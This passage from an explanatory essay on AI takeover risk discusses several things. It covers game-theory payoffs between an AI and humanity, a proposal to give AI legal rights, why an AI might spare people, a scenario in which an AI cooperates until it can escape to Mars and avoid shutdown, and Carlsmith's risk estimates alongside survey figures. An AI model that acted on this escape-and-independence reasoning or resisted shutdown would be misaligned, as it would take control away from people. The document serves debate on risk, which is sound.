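|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for it either way, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

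A contract not to attack would be unenforceable, because the winner would control the courts or leave nobody able to sue. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. If each deal is worth 3 points to each side, each will have earned 5,001 points after 1,667 deals, more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

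They would not give AI every right that people have. A right to copy itself freely, improve itself or keep its activities private could make an AI much stronger without anyone knowing. They also think it would not be enough to forbid owners to erase an AI. People would be giving something up and getting nothing in return, so the AI could not trust them to keep the rule. Property would also make an AI easier to punish, because it would have savings to lose. A fine is little threat to an AI that already expects its owner to erase it.

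Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. In an experiment in Israel, people who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could cheaply replace everything the other produced, as a self-sufficient AI could.

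The calculation also treats the payoff from attacking as fixed at 5,000 points. A victorious AI would invest what it had seized, and in an economy that doubled every year, that would soon be worth far more. Trade has to compete with this growth, so the argument depends on whether people add more to the AI's output than the land and energy they use could add without them. This is the same problem that arises with comparative advantage, and it remains however many deals the two sides make.

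Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AI of moderate power, for which an all-out fight would be risky. They accept that an AI able to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from us. Even in their peaceful version of the game, each side should attack if it expects the other to. They think legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate. In a footnote, they suggest another way to keep peace attractive: a system that would destroy resources valuable to AI after a successful takeover. It would work like nuclear deterrence and carry the same risk of going off by mistake.

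Salib and Goldstein use the Portuguese Inquisition to explain why an AI would need legal protection from people. The Inquisition went after wealthy merchants of Jewish descent because it could seize everything they owned. It carried on even though this damaged Portugal's trade and made foreign merchants reluctant to do business there. The example is less comforting if AI becomes the stronger side, because people would then be in the merchants' position.

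### How little it would cost to spare people

An AI that gained nothing from people might still spare them because keeping them alive would take so few resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky instead concludes from this figure that human survival would depend on whether the AI cared about people, however large or small the solar system.

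His readers found the comparison with Arnault less convincing than he did. One noted that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. The reply was that rich people choose their own causes, so a stranger still can't expect money from them. But unlike a stranger asking for money, humanity would have built the AI and would already be there, so the AI would have to decide what to do with people.

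Several readers wanted Yudkowsky to answer a more careful argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks a superintelligent AI might care about people slightly, as people care slightly about many things. That could be enough if keeping people alive took almost no resources, but it might not be. One reader imagined an AI willing to pay a dollar for your survival in an economy that was taking the Earth apart for materials. Air, food and a safe place to live would no longer be free, and a dollar would not buy them. The AI might also care about the wrong thing. If it valued some process in the human brain, it might fill the world with chips that imitated that process and have no use for the rest of the person.

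An AI would also have to give up much more to spare people at the beginning. One that already collected most of the Sun's light would lose very little by giving up the Earth's share, but one that had just become self-sufficient would have its mines, factories and power stations here. Leaving the planet to people would mean giving up nearly everything within reach. If its energy supply doubled every year, it would take about 31 years to grow from the sunlight that falls on the Earth to the Sun's whole output. People would have to survive the early years, when the AI would have the most to lose by sparing them.

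Leaving people free would also be riskier for an AI than only keeping them alive. People who had built one powerful AI could build another, which might compete with the first for resources. The first AI could prevent this by watching everyone closely or by taking away their computers. Keeping people alive under those conditions would take little sunlight, but they would have lost control of their future.

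Some of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that an AI might spare people out of caution. It could not rule out other powerful AIs in the universe, perhaps built by other species, that might learn how it had treated its makers. One reader asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would find out. An AI that destroyed its makers to save a tiny part of its resources might struggle to gain anyone's trust later.

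This precaution would take few resources, but whether it worked would depend on what the other powers value. They might consider people too weak to count as partners, so that harming people would be no evidence of how the AI treats its equals. They might even prefer that humanity was gone. The AI also might not have to keep people alive to be safe, since a good set of records could be enough. Yudkowsky has mentioned the possibility that it would store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

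### Leaving instead of fighting

An AI that wanted freedom from human control could leave the Earth instead of conquering it. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) argues that most writing about conflict with AI wrongly assumes that both sides must compete for one planet. Machines don't need air or farmland. Mars has carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in its atmosphere and ice, common metals in its rocks and probably most of the rarer materials that industry needs. Potapov thinks machines could build an independent industry there, or somewhere similar, over several decades to a century.

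For much of that time, a base on Mars could make its heavy parts locally but would have to import chips and precision tools from Earth, like the lunar factory that NASA's team designed. If the AI attacked people, it would lose those imports when it needed them most. Potapov therefore expects a patient AI to cooperate at first. As it moved more of its computers and factories off the Earth, people would be less able to shut it down. It would then have less reason to fear them, and might have no reason to fight them by the time it was strong enough to do so.

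This is a real alternative, and it is missing from models in which an AI can only obey or fight. But people would have to keep supplying an AI that was openly working to escape their control. Potapov acknowledges that humans could not credibly promise to keep cooperating, and that the AI might be unable to prove it would not turn on them. The AI also might not want to wait decades for Mars, perhaps because it expected rivals, when the Earth already had power stations and chip factories.

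Moving away would also not end every conflict. Machines that spread through the solar system could still block some of the Earth's sunlight with their solar collectors. An AI with most of its industry in space would have more energy than people and be out of their reach, so it could return at any time. Potapov claims only that independence would remove fear of shutdown and competition for the Earth's resources as causes of war, not that it would make an AI kind. How the AI treated people after that would depend on its values.

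### An independent AI that means well

A self-sufficient AI might still follow instructions, accept correction and share what it produced. Its independence could even be useful. For example, it could keep the power on if a pandemic forced human engineers to stay home. An independent AI with good values need not be a catastrophe, and people might live far better with it than they do now.

Some people who accept this would still not want to depend on an independent AI's goodwill, partly because mistakes would be harder to correct. If developers get an AI's values slightly wrong while it still needs people, they have some chance of noticing and retraining it. Once it is independent, they can correct it only if it lets them, and that depends on the values that might be wrong.

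Good values might also not last. Suppose, in Lo and Zhao's model, that helping uses 5 per cent of a copy's resources and that people treat helpful and selfish copies alike. After 50 generations of AI, or roughly one human generation, a lineage that always helped would have shrunk to about 8 per cent of its original size relative to a selfish one. The first independent AIs could therefore be generous and still be outcompeted by selfish ones. They could prevent this by working together to stop selfish rivals from spreading, but they would have to do so indefinitely.

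Others object even to an AI whose values are good and never change. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. People under a benevolent AI would be in a similar position. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought we would be its pets at best. Individuals might have a great deal of freedom, but human choices would no longer affect where civilisation went.

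Another reader saw nothing in human nature that made dependence on a more powerful AI unacceptable, because most people grow up in the care of much more powerful parents and remember it fondly. But parents usually want their children to outgrow that dependence, and the young of most species do. People would not outgrow their dependence on an AI that kept getting more capable.

A well-meaning AI could try to meet Pettit's objection by giving people a veto over its decisions. States do something like this with constitutions, which work partly because soldiers, judges and officials can refuse to help a government that breaks them. A self-sufficient AI wouldn't need human help, so although it might honour the veto for thousands of years, nobody could make it do so.

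## How probable the whole argument is

For an AI to escape human control for good, several uncertain things would all have to happen. The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second if the first has happened. If there is a 50 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, and a 40 per cent chance that the organisers will cancel a match if it rains, the chance that it rains and they cancel is 20 per cent. Longer chains work the same way, and each step's probability is the chance of that step if all the earlier ones have happened.

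### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) used such a chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. His premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some skills that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, about the same premises.

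| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Carlsmith's chance that the chain holds this far | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
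| Damage: some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of harm | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's total was therefore about 5 per cent. He would have added a percentage point or two for similar scenarios that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent. He warned that the numbers were unstable. His original central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

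None of the six premises requires AI to be self-sufficient. Carlsmith expects automated factories to help an AI that seeks power, but he also lists ways it could use human workers. An AI that meant to kill everyone and keep operating would also need machines that can do the physical work. Cotra's and Lee's forecasts of self-sufficient AI differ so much that this additional requirement alone could make their overall probabilities differ about fivefold, although both might consider self-sufficiency more likely if AI had already taken power.

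The next table shows what happens to Carlsmith's original total when some of his inputs change.

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Capability becomes certain | 7.9% |
| Alignment difficulty rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Alignment difficulty and disempowerment both rise to 80% | 20.6% |
| All six premises are at 90% | 53.1% |
| Disempowerment falls from 40% to 5% | 0.6% |

Doubling the probability of any premise doubles the overall probability, but only a premise at 50 per cent or less can double. New evidence about alignment or about people's ability to stop an AI could therefore raise Carlsmith's estimate much more than new evidence about capability. Strong evidence against any one premise could bring the estimate close to zero.

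The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that developers would be able to build such systems, would want to, and would struggle to make them safe, but they put the probability of the whole chain at only 1 per cent. They thought trillion-dollar damage much less likely than he did, and gave only a 5 per cent chance that it would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. They also gave only a 40 per cent chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. That last estimate depends partly on whether a future run by AI could still be a good one, which is a question about values, and skill at predicting events such as elections does little to answer it.

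### Whether long chains mislead

People often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Splitting the story into premises makes people examine each one, including weak ones they might otherwise miss. Carlsmith warns that forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to happen first.

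Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that splitting an argument into stages can itself lower the probability people give it. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance that he would pass the last two. Prediction markets put that chance at 74 per cent, and Trump won the nomination.

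Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people don't revise their estimates enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. Carlsmith's premises could be linked in a similar way. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, alignment difficulty and disempowerment are each 70 per cent likely, and if it isn't, they are each 10 per cent likely. Each then has an average probability of 40 per cent, as in Carlsmith's table. Multiplying the averages gives 16 per cent, but the chance that both are true is 25 per cent, because they tend to be true together. Using that figure would raise Carlsmith's total from 5 to 8 per cent. He meant his figure for disempowerment to allow for such links already, so the correction applies only if he didn't allow for them enough.

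People also avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never gives any stage more than 80 per cent can't give a six-stage event more than 26 per cent, however likely it is. To test for this, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak test, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. The superforecasters' median answers multiply to 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the 1 per cent they gave for the chain as a whole. The gap is in the direction Yudkowsky predicts, but multiplying medians from different people can produce a gap even if nobody is biased.

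Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises similar objections to an estimate by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got 2.6 per cent. The blogger knew of Yudkowsky's argument and replied that he had assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms answers with a deliberately bad chain, in which a cautious-sounding 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligent AI each year gives humanity only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred years. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether one breaks disaster or survival into steps.

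A chain also describes only one route to the outcome. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which catastrophe requires all six conditions, with that of Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, in which any of several conditions would be enough. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent much too low. That estimate leaves out people who use obedient AI to do terrible harm and gradual disempowerment where no AI seeks power, so it is a lower estimate for AI catastrophe in general. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that blocking one route doesn't settle the overall risk until somebody has checked the others.

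Listing many routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability, just as listing many stages can shrink it. Ten routes with a 5 per cent chance each would give about 40 per cent if they were independent, but much less if they all relied on the same doubtful assumption. The arithmetic is valid in both cases. One of Yudkowsky's readers recalled from a forecasting project that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. The method is useful for finding where two people disagree, but much less reliable for producing a final number.

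### What different groups have answered

Other researchers have asked groups for the final number directly. Their questions differ, so the answers are only roughly comparable.

| Group and date | What they estimated | Sample | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 89 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | Part of a group of 80 experts | Median 3% |
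| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 1,321 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience before a Harvard talk, March 2026 | The same, if companies can develop AI largely unimpeded | 89 | Median between 40% and 60% |
| AI language models, November 2026 | The same as in 2023 | 241 models | Median 10% |

The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The tournament counted only extinction, which RAND's researchers found very hard to bring about, so its estimates are lower than they would be if it had included takeovers that people would survive.

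Half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a probability of 5 per cent or less, but a minority gave very high ones, which raised the mean. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Limiting the question to the next hundred years seems to have made little difference, since *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 per cent for that version.

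The 2026 samples are weaker evidence of informed opinion. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The language models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did, but 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. Their 10 per cent is therefore not an independent opinion, although someone who asks a chatbot might take it for one and think that experts agree.

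### The November 2026 capability forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, recently brought its forecasts forward sharply. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' expectations had hardly changed. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

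Their main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even their most aggressive model put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4 per cent. The surprise is a good reason to expect capable AI sooner, but it also shows that the model predicted the next three months poorly.

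These forecasts cover only capability, the first premise. If capability became certain and Carlsmith's other original figures stayed the same, his total would rise to 7.9 per cent. But those figures might change if AI arrived soon, because developers would have less time to learn how to align it and governments would have less time to respond to early failures. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. However, few robots would be able to do skilled repairs in 2027, so an AI that arrived then would still need people to run its power stations and chip factories.

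*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. That prediction gives no probability, so it can't go in the table beside the surveys.

### Whether debate brings people together

Participants in the 2022 tournament exchanged arguments and earned rewards for persuading each other. At the end, the experts' estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. One participant later said that their group had barely argued, so the tournament was a weak test of whether argument could narrow the gap.

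The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who examined each other's arguments for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. For a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. The two groups disagreed much less about whether AI could eventually go badly wrong than about whether it would do so this century.

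Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed a Harvard audience before and after Soares spoke and answered objections. The median estimate of the risk rose to between 60 and 80 per cent, but the discussion created a difference between newcomers and self-described experts that had not been there before. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The expert group is tiny, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so the result is better evidence that a talk can change newcomers' estimates than that experts judge the risk better.

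By contrast, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the least concerned AI experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21 per cent of the 111 experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence. Learning about the arguments may have made people worry, or people who already worried may have been more likely to look them up. Carlsmith admits a similar problem, since most of the people he discusses the risk with are friends and colleagues who already take it seriously.

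People also start from different assumptions about what would happen by default. Carlsmith has some doubt about his own argument because it describes a very specific way for the future to go, and such predictions are usually wrong. A reader of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that an estimate of 5 per cent means being 95 per cent confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the reader thought was far too confident. Someone who shares Carlsmith's doubt will want evidence that each step towards disaster will happen, while someone who agrees with the reader will want evidence that people will prevent it. Both kinds of evidence are hard to get before anyone has built the AI in question.
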